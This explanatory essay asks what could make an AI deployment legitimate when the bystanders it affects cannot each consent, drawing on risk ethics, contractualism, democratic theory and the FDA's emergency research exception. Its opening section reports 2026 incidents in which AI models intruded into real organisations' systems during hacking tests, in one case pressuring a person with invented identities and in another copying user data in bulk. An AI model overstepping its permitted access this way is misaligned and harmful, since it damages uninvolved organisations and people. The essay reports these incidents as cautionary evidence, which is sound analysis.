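# Legitimizing AI deployments that affect people who cannot individually consent

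## Why can the people affected by an AI deployment not each be asked?

Deploying an AI system means putting it to use, for example by releasing a model to the public. Some of the people it affects are users, who at least chose to use it. Others are bystanders, who neither built the system nor use it. A doctor or researcher who wants to do something risky to a person normally needs that person's informed consent first. AI companies do not ask bystanders for consent, and in most cases they could not. If a company cannot get consent, it has the right to deploy only if something else gives it that right.

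Several events in 2026 illustrate the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, describes four occasions on which its Claude models got into the computer systems of real outside organisations without permission during tests of their hacking skills. The targets were supposed to be fictional and the test environment sealed, but it was connected to the internet by mistake. On 5 August, Meta had admitted to a similar breach in a statement included in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, as Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

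None of these organisations had agreed to take part in a test, and some did not know they had been part of one. By 30 July, the date of its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Individuals were exposed too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that agents had directed harmful activity at "real people and organizations" during its own tests. In one case, according to Ortutay's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), an agent used invented identities to pressure a person.

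These tests ran without some of the safeguards that protect released models, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, so they are poor evidence of how often a released model harms outsiders. But they show what asking would have involved. No company would agree to a break-in, but it could have been asked whether it accepted a small risk that somebody else's test would go wrong. A model release raises the same sort of question for far more people.

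### What informed consent protects

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement, given in advance and with adequate information, to something that will be done to them. Nir Eyal's *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as one party agreeing to a particular act by another party, under a particular description. A patient who agrees to an examination has not agreed to an operation. *The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission published in 1979, breaks informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness.

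American law has a similar rule for the trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. Apart from listed exceptions, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (2011) forbids an investigator to enrol anyone without legally effective consent from that person or a legal representative. The investigator must also give the person enough time to think and keep pressure to a minimum. Kane notes in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (2026) that participants in nearly all studies can change their minds later.

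One reason to require consent is to protect people, who usually know their own interests better than a researcher does. A researcher may also be too eager for a result. But protection cannot be the only reason, because the requirement holds even when everyone else is sure that the patient is choosing badly. For example, doctors may not force a blood transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness of sound mind, even to prevent an injury. This suggests that the requirement also rests on autonomy, a person's authority over their own life, which has been the leading justification since the 1970s.

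Autonomy also does not fully explain why consent is required. Suppose a patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. His refusal is uninformed, so it hardly counts as an autonomous decision, yet the doctors still may not force the operation on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses other possible reasons for requiring consent, including preventing abuse, preserving trust in doctors and keeping people out of one another's power. Philosophers have not settled which is right, but they mostly agree that one non-expert can veto a serious intervention in their own body against the advice of any number of experts, a veto that bystanders to AI lack.

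### Why terms of service do not help

Most AI companies collect nothing closer to consent than a click on "I agree". This is weak consent even from users. Most people do not read the terms, and Kane considers a meaningful opt-out "virtually non-existent" in unregulated consumer apps. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on data governance, adds that constant requests for consent wear people down until they stop paying attention. Commercial law allows much of this. In most sales, the seller has no duty to disclose everything relevant or to check that the buyer has understood it.

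Reading a consent form carefully would not help much. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) gives the example of a writer who agrees to let a company train a model on her work. Nobody can tell her how her style will appear in the model's later output, because even the developers cannot predict it. Any form that tries to describe what a new general-purpose model will do once millions of people are using it has the same problem.

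Unlike users, bystanders never clicked to agree, and one person's agreement with a company cannot waive another person's claims. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A booking agent may cancel another passenger's travel, or a workplace agent may alter a record that colleagues share. The operator can have a complete log of the action while the person affected has no notice of it and no way to get it corrected. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents on such systems and found a clear route for challenging an agent's action in only one. Companies may have unpublished routes that this count misses, but those are not much use to an injured person who cannot find them.

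### Four ways in which asking fails

Asking each person for consent can fail because the person is incapacitated, because nobody can identify the affected people in advance, because there are too many of them to ask, or because the deployment cannot avoid affecting those who refuse. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

In medicine, the familiar reason a person cannot be asked is incapacity. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, a guide for researchers, describes emergency patients who are unconscious, in shock, or without time to weigh risks and benefits. Doctors normally turn to a relative or to instructions the patient left earlier, but in an emergency there is often no representative available. Incapacity has little to do with most bystanders to AI, who are competent adults and could answer if asked.

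Those deploying an AI may not know whom to ask. In one incident that Anthropic described, the effects spread to 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted and had no information about, so no list drawn up beforehand would have included it. In another incident, a model copied user data in bulk from the organisation it had entered. Even if that organisation had agreed to the risk, its users would not have. Social networks raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since information about one person is often held in other people's accounts.

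Then there are the numbers. "You cannot get individual consent for every single person," a practitioner told the interviewers for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025). One might hear that as a complaint about cost, which better software could fix. But the difficulty would remain if asking were free. Suppose that each of *n* people refuses with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each agrees with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that all of them agree is

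(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* = 0.001, 999 people in 1,000 would say yes, a level of support that hardly any policy enjoys. A group of 100 would then agree unanimously about 90% of the time, a group of 1,000 about 37% of the time, and a group of 10,000 roughly once in 20,000 times. For a group of 10,000 to have an even chance of agreeing unanimously, each person's chance of refusing would have to fall to about one in 14,000.

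The independence assumption makes things look somewhat worse than they are. People influence one another, and where refusals cluster, unanimity becomes likelier for the same average rate of refusal. In the extreme case where all 10,000 always think alike, the probability climbs back to 99.9%. I would not put much weight on this for AI, since a technology that people argue about in public will have some firm opponents in any large group. (A veto is also worth money, which gives even the indifferent a reason to hold out for payment.)

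Still, large medical trials can enrol thousands of people with the consent of every one of them, because anyone who refuses is left out. In the example above, about ten of the 10,000 would refuse, and a trial would proceed with the other 9,990. A few refusals prevent this only when the people who refuse cannot be spared the effects, as is the case with much of what a released model does. Someone who never uses the model can still receive a fraudulent message generated by it, or lose work to a firm that uses it. The ten refusals would therefore either stop the release for everybody or have no effect.

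Whether the people affected can each be asked depends partly on the system's design. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on AI assistants, covers proposals for devices that listen or watch: visible signs that they are recording, consent on the spot, and an opt-out for people nearby. Where such measures work, the developer can and should ask. They don't help people who are affected but never come near the device.

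Even with these fixes, consent would only let people accept or reject options that somebody else has already chosen. For a technology that will affect a whole society, the choice of options may matter more than the final yes or no.

### Legitimacy, acceptance and safety

A decision made without individual consent is not always wrong. Governments change traffic rules in ways that alter how many people die on the roads, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, nobody thinks that each citizen must agree first. But a traffic authority has a recognised right to decide for other people, which a private company does not obviously have.

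Here, "legitimacy" means the right to make a decision that binds or exposes others. Social scientists often use the word to mean that the public in fact accepts a decision or an institution. An elected legislature may be entitled to pass a tax that most people hate, and a company may release a product that everyone likes without having had the right to impose its risks on the neighbours. An opinion poll measures acceptance, which can be evidence of legitimacy in the sense used here but cannot settle whether a decision is legitimate.

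Legitimacy is also separate from safety. Informed consent is a requirement of legitimacy, and it can forbid a treatment that would only help the patient, while a patient can freely agree to a dangerous one. Company statements about the 2026 incidents dealt mostly with safety. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google said its model's intrusions had caused no damage and that it did not regard them as misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what a model's developers intend. Anthropic, by contrast, called its own models' conduct reckless. Even if both judgements are correct, the three companies in Google's case could still ask who decided that they should bear the risk.

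The need for consent also comes in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it grows with the risk, impact and controversy of a medical intervention, and with how "conflicted and unsupervised" the practitioner is. An AI company that earns money from a release and judges for itself whether the release is safe enough is close to the kind of practitioner who most needs consent in medicine.

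### A precedent from emergency medicine

Medicine has faced a version of this problem. Doctors cannot learn which treatments work for cardiac arrest without trying them on people in cardiac arrest, who are in no state to agree. On 2 October 1996 the FDA issued a rule for such trials, *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996), and called it a "narrow exception" to the consent requirement. Researchers often call this emergency research exception EFIC, for "exception from informed consent". The current text, eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, leaves the decision to a review board, a committee that must approve research on people and can refuse it. Researchers must also, among other conditions, consult the communities from which patients will come, tell the public about the trial, and have an independent committee monitor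 the results. The regulators accepted that consent was impossible, but they specified what had to replace it instead of leaving the decision to the researchers. Three decades of trials have since produced evidence on how well these substitutes work. The comparison with AI is loose in one respect, because the rule was written for patients who cannot answer, whereas most bystanders to an AI release could answer but would have no way to stay out of it if they said no.

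## What can justify a risk that people have not agreed to?

Almost everything people do puts strangers at some small risk. A driver may hit a pedestrian, and a coal fire adds slightly to the neighbours' chance of illness. If each person had an absolute right not to face such risks, everyone could veto everyone else's activities. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways of weakening the right. The right could apply only to risks above a certain probability, or it could be overridden in some cases, with a duty to compensate each time. Holm finds serious practical problems with both. A probability cut-off is hard to defend because, as the philosopher Robert Nozick observed, people who believe in such rights do not normally make an exception for small harms, and count even stealing a penny as a violation.

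Risk analysts commonly avoid the question of consent by approving an activity when its total expected benefits exceed its total expected harms. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, tests this method on a gas leak in a factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas leads to ten, so by this method the manager should send the repairman. Hansson argues that a rational manager could still refuse, because it would be unfair to put so much of the risk on one person.

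He therefore starts from everyone's right not to face risks that other people create, which other considerations can override. Anyone who creates such a risk needs a good enough reason, but philosophers disagree about what counts as good enough.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can release a model that would give each of 100 million users a small benefit. The release would also expose 10,000 bystanders, whom nobody can identify beforehand, to a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, so about ten of them would suffer it. The bystanders would gain nothing.

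To compare the verdicts, we can assume a benefit of $20 per user and a harm of $500,000. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) uses the second figure as the sum that would fully make up for an injury such as the loss of an arm. Many philosophers would object to pricing harms, and no payment makes up for a death, but the figures show how much the views differ.

The users gain $2 billion in total, and the bystanders' expected loss is $5 million. Anyone who decides just by comparing total gains with expected losses would release the model, even if each user gained only six cents.

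### Hypothetical consent

When people cannot be asked whether they accept a risk, one possible justification is that they would have accepted it. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) begins with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent for this. She cannot give it, but she surely would if she were awake, and that seems to make the treatment permissible. Some philosophers defend the state's authority in the same way, arguing that most citizens never agreed to it but rational citizens would have.

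Enoch discusses two objections. The first, which goes back to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that imagined consent is no consent at all, just as nobody should get a medal because she would have won under other conditions. The second is that imagined consent adds no justification of its own. The patient would agree to treatment because she wants to live, and that wish is already a reason to treat her.

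In reply, he distinguishes two things that people value as autonomy. One is living by one's own deepest commitments, which he calls nonalienation, and the other is having the last word, which he calls sovereignty. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation. Suppose a doctor withholds blood from an unconscious Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it. The fact that she would have refused helps justify the doctor's decision, even if the doctor believes none of her doctrines.

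But hypothetical consent cannot protect a person's sovereignty, meaning their right to decide for themselves. Enoch imagines his daughter keeping the salt from him at dinner for the sake of his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but if he insists on having it, the decision is his, and what he would have decided in other circumstances is irrelevant.

Most bystanders to AI are awake and competent, so a company's guess about whether they would consent does not replace their actual answer. The company also cannot claim to be respecting their deepest commitments, because it does not know who they are. If it did guess, it should probably assume they would refuse, since the release exposes them to a risk and offers them nothing in return.

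In another version of the argument, people choose rules before they know their own place in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts two accounts of what they would choose. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that each person has an equal chance of ending up as anyone. In the example, each would have a 1 in 10 million chance of being a harmed bystander. That is an expected loss of five cents against an expected gain of almost $20, so they would accept the release. The philosopher John Rawls assumed that they know nothing about their chances and would therefore make the worst position as good as possible. They would probably reject the release, at least without compensation, because the worst position is that of a harmed bystander.

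Both men were theorizing about a whole social order, so applying their theories to a single product release stretches them. But their disagreement is a problem for anyone who hopes that imagined agreement will settle whether a risk is justified. Hansson objects that people may reasonably follow different rules for choosing under uncertainty, and that nobody has shown they would reach a consensus. If they all follow the same rule, that rule determines the choice and their agreement adds little.

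### Benefit to each person, and fair exchange

One person's gain does not make up for another person's loss, so it seems that nobody should face a risk unless she herself can expect a greater benefit from it. The release fails this rule because the 10,000 bystanders gain nothing. It would pass only if it were worth more than $500 to each of them, a thousandth of the harm.

The rule would also forbid most of modern life. Hansson points out that he gains nothing from a stranger's driving in Stockholm, though it may injure him or pollute his air. He first revises the rule to let people exchange the same risk, so you may drive near me if I may drive near you. This is still too narrow because people benefit from different things. Someone may live beside a factory whose product she never uses, while using a product from another factory that pollutes somebody else's neighbourhood. Hansson therefore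 lets people exchange different risks and benefits through a social system, as long as each person benefits overall.

Even this would allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore also requires fairness. A person may face a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

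Whether the release passes now depends on facts outside the example. The 10,000 may be getting a fair exchange if they use other technologies whose risks fall on other people, but not if they rarely benefit from new technology and often bear its burdens. An AI company would find this hard to check for people it cannot identify.

Hansson does not say how large the system is, which is the main weakness of his proposal. A company could include all of modern technology, from which nearly everyone gains, and then excuse almost any single risk. He calls the criterion preliminary and accepts that it needs further specification. In its defence, he says that a company can no longer just show that a risk is small compared with the total benefit, but must also explain why it may expose this particular person. That is an improvement, although the company can still define the system to suit itself.

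### Justification to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. This is a form of contractualism, the view that morality consists of rules people could justify to one another. The test does not require anyone's actual agreement, because it concerns the reasons that people in a given position would have.

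Endörfer explains two limits on those reasons. Each objection must come from a single person's point of view, so people cannot pool small complaints into a large one. And it is unreasonable to reject a principle when every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Together these limits forbid killing one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort. In the worked example, the $2 billion total therefore doesn't count, and one user's $20 must be weighed against one bystander's complaint.

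Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, thinks this approach can explain why it may be reasonable to accept a risk of harm that nobody could accept as a direct attack. But he finds it hard to say what "direct" means, especially if it depends on whether people intend a harm or merely foresee it. The company does not want anyone to get hurt, yet it knows about ten people will.

Contractualists disagree about how much weight to give one bystander's complaint. Those who judge *ex ante*, before anyone knows who will suffer, discount the harm by its probability, which makes it $500. Those who judge *ex post* count the full $500,000, because they know that somebody will suffer the harm. Either way, the complaint outweighs a user's $20 gain, so the release fails. For the release to pass, a user must gain at least $500 on the *ex ante* view and $500,000 on the *ex post* view, compared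 with about five cents if one adds up everyone's gains and losses.

Most contractualist writing on risk uses cases with much lower odds. In Endörfer's main example, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of injury from falling aircraft parts. The expected number of injuries is again ten. But each person's discounted complaint is worth only 50 cents, so *ex ante* contractualists allow air travel. They could not defend the AI release by pointing to aviation, because each bystander to the release faces a risk a thousand times greater.

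James (2012) describes a dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. Judging *ex post* makes most public policy hard to justify, while judging *ex ante* may reduce to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In the example, this would happen if all 100,010,000 people had the same chance of being a user or a bystander. Each would then expect to gain almost $20 and lose five cents, and nobody would have a strong complaint. The *ex ante* verdict can therefore depend on how much the company knows about who its bystanders will be, which gives the company a reason not to find out.

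Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) proposes avoiding this problem by discounting complaints only for objective chance, not for ignorance. If ten bystanders already use the one program that the model will break, they are almost certain to suffer, even though nobody knows their names, so on Steuwer's view their complaints should keep almost their full weight. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019) would count both the harms that occur and the risks that people have to live under.

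Endörfer's own objection to the *ex ante* view concerns compensation. The company could pay $500 to every bystander in advance or $500,000 to each of the ten or so who are injured. Both schemes cost about $5 million, and both are worth $500 to a bystander who does not yet know whether she will be injured. An *ex ante* contractualist therefore has no reason to prefer compensating the injured. If the company instead paid everyone in advance, it could tell a woman who had lost an arm that it had already paid her, which Endörfer calls callous.

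Defenders of the *ex ante* view can answer that we all have a duty to help an injured person, whatever we paid her beforehand. Endörfer replies that a duty to give only emergency aid would leave her much worse off than full compensation. A duty generous enough to restore her would also satisfy an *ex post* contractualist, so defenders could no longer claim that the *ex ante* view is more permissive. They can also appeal to people's fear of risk, but a slightly larger payment in advance would offset that. In the AI case they can answer that nobody knows whom to pay in advance, but this practical difficulty doesn't resolve the objection of principle.

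The release becomes permissible *ex post* if the company fully compensates each injured person, because nobody is left with a complaint large enough to block it. This would cost about five cents per user. Compensation cannot remove the complaint if the harm is death. Endörfer would then allow the release only if it prevented more harms of similar gravity than it caused, so a small convenience could not justify ten deaths. Similarly, we let ambulances ignore traffic rules because they save more people than they hit.

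This protection has a gap, because Endörfer applies the *ex post* test only when it is close to certain that someone will suffer. If the 10,000 risks are independent, the chance that everyone escapes is about 1 in 22,000, so the test clearly applies. But copies of a model share faults, and a single fault could harm either all 10,000 people or nobody. If each person's risk is still 1 in 1,000, the expected number of cases is still ten, but there is a 99.9% chance that nobody suffers. An *ex post* contractualist could then discount the harm, which would give people less protection from one disaster than from ten scattered injuries.

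### Authorisation by a public body

These arguments give the bystanders no part in the decision, and the company could work through all of them in private. Political philosophers often start instead by asking who may decide. People disagree about which risks are worth taking, and a risk that falls on everyone needs one decision for everyone. If each person has an equal share in choosing the body that decides, no private party is simply imposing its will on the rest. On this view, the release is legitimate if such a body approves it within its legal powers, but not if the company acts alone. The body could properly either approve or refuse the release in the example.

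Political scientists distinguish three kinds of legitimacy that are useful for judging such bodies. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in government, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process in between and depends on whether officials work competently and openly, answer for what they do and listen to the people concerned. She describes input as government *by* the people, output as government *for* the people and throughput as government *with* the people.

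If an elected parliament sets up an agency to license AI models, the election supplies input legitimacy. The agency supplies throughput if it publishes its evidence, hears objections and explains its decision. The release supplies output if the model turns out to be useful and reasonably safe. A company that decides alone can offer output and perhaps throughput, but it lacks input because nobody elected it. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) argues that throughput is indispensable but cannot replace the other two. A thorough safety review would therefore not, by itself, give a company the right to decide.

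A national government can license software that affects people abroad, who have no vote in its elections. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) describe people who have a great deal at stake in a state's decisions but no democratic means of influencing them. If half of the 10,000 bystanders live abroad, a national licence gives the company no authority from those 5,000 people. One defence of national decisions is that neighbours affect one another most, so a territorial electorate roughly matches the people with something at stake. This argument fits a factory better than a model that anyone can reach online. Governments could agree on joint approval, but that helps only people whose governments take part and represent them.

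### A say for everyone affected

It may be better to start from the effects. Fung and Gray state the all-affected principle as the idea that people should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren 2017) argues that having a say lets people govern their lives together with the others they depend on, instead of being at the mercy of forces they barely control. The bystanders therefore have a claim to a say in the release, wherever they live.

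In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin shows that giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision could mean including almost everyone in the world. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which in turn depends on who may vote. Goodin avoids this circle by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Critics take the result as proof that the principle is useless for drawing up an electorate, but Goodin accepts it as an ideal. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he argues that ideally there would be no limits on who may vote, only on what they may vote about.

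A world electorate would not necessarily protect the bystanders, since users outnumber them by 10,000 to one in the example. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby) discusses whether people with more at stake should have more votes. If votes were proportional to stakes, each bystander would get 25 votes for each user's one, because a bystander's expected loss of $500 is 25 times a user's gain. If everyone voted out of self-interest, the bystanders would still lose by 400 to one, with 250,000 votes against 100 million. That is also the ratio of the users' total gain ($2 billion) to the bystanders' total expected loss ($5 million), so weighted voting would give the same answer as adding up the benefits and harms.

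Another proposal they discuss, by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. Bystanders could save their votes for the decisions that threatened them most, but only if they knew which ones those were.

A defender of the principle can reply that only significant effects should count, as Warren's wording suggests. A 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm is significant, and a $20 benefit probably is not. The bystanders would then have a say and most of the users would not, so the release would probably be rejected. That result depends almost entirely on how large an effect must be to count as significant. The principle also doesn't specify what form a say should take, and it need not be a vote.

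### Four recurring conditions

The views disagree about the release, but four conditions come up repeatedly. The first is that the people at risk have a fair prospect of benefit, either from the release or from a wider exchange. The second is that they or their representatives can influence the decision beforehand. The third is that the decision-maker is answerable to them, must give reasons, and can be overruled or removed by someone else. The fourth is that those who suffer harm receive redress.

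*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) gives some support to the third. It distinguishes those who bear a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it, and looks for troubling combinations of these roles. In the example, the company decides and benefits, while the bystanders only bear the risk.

In the table, "no" means that people who hold the view reject the condition as a general requirement, though they may welcome it in a particular case.

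| View | Fair prospect of benefit | A say | Answerable decider | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up benefits and harms | No | No | No | No |
| Hypothetical consent | Usually | No | No | If people would have demanded it |
| Benefit to each person exposed | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fair exchange | Yes, across the system | No | No | Where fairness needs it |
| *Ex ante* contractualism | No | No | No | Disputed |
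| *Ex post* contractualism | No | No | No | Yes, where harm is foreseeable and money can repair it |
| Public authorisation | No | Yes, through elections | Yes | No |
| All-affected principle | No | Yes | Only as a means to a say | No |

No view requires all four. The demands for benefit and redress come mostly from the moral theories, and the other two come from the political theories. Contractualists reject the first condition because they sometimes allow a person to bear a small risk for the sake of others, as when people who never fly live under flight paths. They also do not require that people have an actual say, although Endörfer borrows the philosopher Peter Railton's warning that compensation must not become "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others".

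Redress is a harder condition to meet than its cost of five cents per user suggests. The ten injured people would first have to discover that the model had harmed them, and then find someone who would hear their claim. Shi and DiFranzo almost never found a route for such claims in their review of AI agents.

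## What does the emergency research exception require?

In the early 1990s, US researchers had no clear way to run a risky trial on patients who could not consent. The Common Rule, which governs research that federal departments fund or conduct, lets a review board waive consent only if a study poses minimal risk, as Michigan State University explains. A trial of a new treatment for cardiac arrest poses more than minimal risk. From about 1980, some researchers used "deferred consent", enrolling patients first and asking for agreement afterwards. That practice ended in mid-1993 and the trials stopped, according to comments that the FDA discusses in the preamble to its final rule, *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996).

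The FDA declined to bring back deferred consent. It argued that nobody can meaningfully consent to a treatment after the patient has received it, because by then it is too late to prevent it. But it also thought the research had to resume. Doctors were using many emergency treatments that nobody had tested properly, and later trials showed that some standard ones were useless or harmful. The agency describes this history in *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research*, guidance it issued in 2011 and updated in 2013.

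After a congressional hearing and a public forum, the FDA proposed a rule in September 1995 and allowed 45 days for comments. It received about 90, most of them favourable, including those from medical societies, industry associations and patient groups such as the National Stroke Association. The 16 opponents were generally individuals who thought consent should never be waived. Some cited Nazi Germany, and some complained that people who opposed the research would have no way to opt out.

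The FDA replied that unconscious patients cannot direct their ordinary treatment either. This comparison is only partly convincing, because a doctor treating an unconscious patient chooses whatever seems best for that patient, while a trial assigns treatment at random, partly to benefit future patients. The agency also relied on the Belmont Report's principle that people who cannot decide for themselves are entitled to extra protection.

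The final rule became section 50.24 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), issued a matching waiver of its own consent requirements on the same day, and both took effect on 1 November 1996. The HHS waiver excludes research on pregnant women, fetuses and prisoners, according to the department's letter *Informed Consent Requirements in Emergency Research* (1996). The FDA chose not to override state and local law, so a state can add protections or forbid such research.

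The rule has hardly changed since 1996. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent; Technical Amendment* (1999) corrected errors in the published text. As of 13 August 2026, the eCFR lists only the 1996 publication as the rule's source. In December 2023 the FDA separately allowed boards to waive consent for trials that pose minimal risk, but this does not help researchers who study cardiac arrest.

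### Which trials qualify

Suppose a company, the trial's sponsor, wants to test a drug that may limit brain damage after the heart stops. Paramedics in three cities would give 1,000 people in cardiac arrest the usual resuscitation plus an injection of either the drug or a placebo, chosen at random. Each city has its own review board and its own investigator, the doctor who runs the trial there.

The board must find that the patients' lives are in danger, that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and that a valid study is necessary to learn whether the drug is safe and effective. Death need not be immediate, so strokes and head injuries can qualify. A treatment counts as unproven if it is standard practice but nobody has tested it rigorously, and as unsatisfactory if, for example, few patients survive with it. Experts must also be uncertain which treatment is better (clinical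 equipoise). The FDA considers this requirement met if a reasonable minority of medical professionals think the new treatment is at least as good as the standard one.

The board must also find that consent is not feasible. This means that the patients' condition prevents them from consenting, treatment has to start before their legal representatives could consent, and there is no reasonable way to identify the patients in advance. If an operation carries a known risk of a complication, for example, researchers may be able to ask patients before surgery. They may then enrol only those who agreed, as the FDA explains in an information sheet on the rule.

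Taking part must offer patients a prospect of direct benefit. Animal and other preclinical studies must support that prospect, and the risks must be reasonable given the patients' condition and the standard treatment. Half the patients in the example would get a placebo, which is not expected to help them. The FDA answers that patients on standard treatment are no worse off than they would be without a trial. The drug could still harm those who get it. The board therefore judges the benefit in advance, much as *ex ante* contractualists judge a risk, and the drug only has to be a reasonable gamble for each patient.

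Finally, the trial must be impracticable without the exception. The FDA expects researchers to use consenting patients if the results would also apply to those who cannot consent, or if using them would not delay the research unduly. If the company asked heart patients for consent in advance, and only one in 500 of them had a cardiac arrest during the trial, it would need consent from 500,000 people to enrol 1,000. A board could reasonably call that impracticable. One commenter wanted the FDA to rule out convenience, cost and speed as reasons for using the exception. The FDA does accept speed as a reason, and leaves boards to judge how much delay is too much.

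Another commenter thought this condition was unfair because it leaves patients who cannot consent out of a trial that would be good for them, just because others can consent. The FDA answered that nobody has a right to join a trial. It ranked a patient's own consent above a representative's, and a representative's above the exception. A prospect of benefit is therefore necessary but not sufficient for enrolling people without consent.

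### Who can refuse for the patient

Researchers must still look for somebody who can speak for the patient. The trial plan has to define the therapeutic window, the time after the collapse in which the drug could work. Within that window, the investigator must try to reach the patient's legally authorized representative, who can legally consent for her. If no representative is available, the investigator must try to reach another family member and ask whether they object to her taking part.

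Suppose the window is 15 minutes and the ambulance takes eight to arrive. The paramedics have seven minutes left, and the drug probably becomes less useful during that time. The FDA does not expect them to use all seven minutes looking for a relative who could consent. The board decides beforehand how long they should try, perhaps one minute. In one minute, they could ask a husband who is in the room, but they would probably not reach a daughter at work.

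The patient stays out of the trial if a representative refuses or a family member objects, even verbally. A patient who is conscious enough can also refuse. A relative who is not the legal representative can block enrolment but cannot give valid consent. If relatives disagree, they and the researcher must settle the matter before the patient can join, which in a cardiac arrest probably means leaving the patient out. The investigator has to report attempts to contact representatives and relatives to the board when it reviews the trial again.

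After enrolment, researchers must tell the patient about the trial at the earliest feasible opportunity. If she is still incapacitated, they must tell her representative or, if none is available, a family member. Whoever is told can end her participation without penalty. If she dies before researchers reach her representative or family, they must still tell them about the trial where feasible.

The right to stop does little for a patient whose treatment is a single injection, because the patient has already taken the risk. The FDA rejected deferred consent for much the same reason, though it does not treat this later notice as consent. Patients also cannot remove data that researchers have already collected, because the FDA thinks that letting them do so could badly bias the results.

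In response to a commenter, the FDA also required that she be told whether any compensation or medical treatment is available if the trial injures her. But section 50.24 does not require anyone to pay compensation, so a trial can comply fully without offering redress, one of the four conditions that recur in theories of justified risk.

### What community consultation is for

Before enrolling anyone, the company needs permission from both the FDA and the boards. It must submit a separate application to the FDA, even if the agency already has one for the same drug, and wait for written authorization. Each board also needs the agreement of a licensed physician who is not otherwise involved in the trial.

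The board reviews the plan for community consultation together with the trial design. Researchers must consult representatives of the community where the trial will take place and the community from which patients will come. *Planned Emergency Research* (2022), a policy of the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, defines the first as the hospital, city or region around the study site, and the second as people whose health or other characteristics make them more likely to be enrolled.

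In the example, the investigator would need to reach heart patients and their families as well as the city's residents. The FDA suggests checking the records of the last 50 to 100 patients with the condition for their age, sex and ethnicity. Representatives can include clergy, activists and leaders of patient groups, but informing elected officials is not enough.

The FDA's guidance gives four aims for consultation. Researchers show respect for people by telling them about the trial in advance, and the people affected can give the board "meaningful input" before it decides. Representatives can point out harms to the community as a whole. Including people at risk of the condition shows some respect for the autonomy of the eventual patients, because the two groups are likely to have similar views.

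This last aim is close to hypothetical consent, and the Indian Health Service, a federal health agency, raised a problem with it in 1995. Researchers may fail to get a representative's consent because the family has no telephone, or because it distrusts research and would refuse. Waiving consent is much easier to defend in the first case. The FDA agreed that it would be unethical to waive consent where people would refuse if asked, and cited consultation as one way the rule deals with this.

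But communities are rarely unanimous. If 20% of the people at risk would refuse, and researchers cannot identify them, a trial with 1,000 patients will enrol about 200 people against their wishes. The rule sets no limit on how much opposition is acceptable. The FDA says only that a board may decide against a trial in a community that raises strenuous objections. A board can also exclude a group that objects, such as a religious sect, if paramedics can recognise its members.

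The FDA leaves much else to the boards. It sets no minimum number of meetings or participants, and it accepts that boards will have to judge how representative the people consulted are. It expects more consultation for a new drug tested against a placebo than for a comparison of well-known treatments. Researchers do not have to offer people a way to opt out in advance, such as a bracelet, and nobody has to evaluate whether the consultation worked. Much of the guidance is only advice, in which "should" means recommended, not required.

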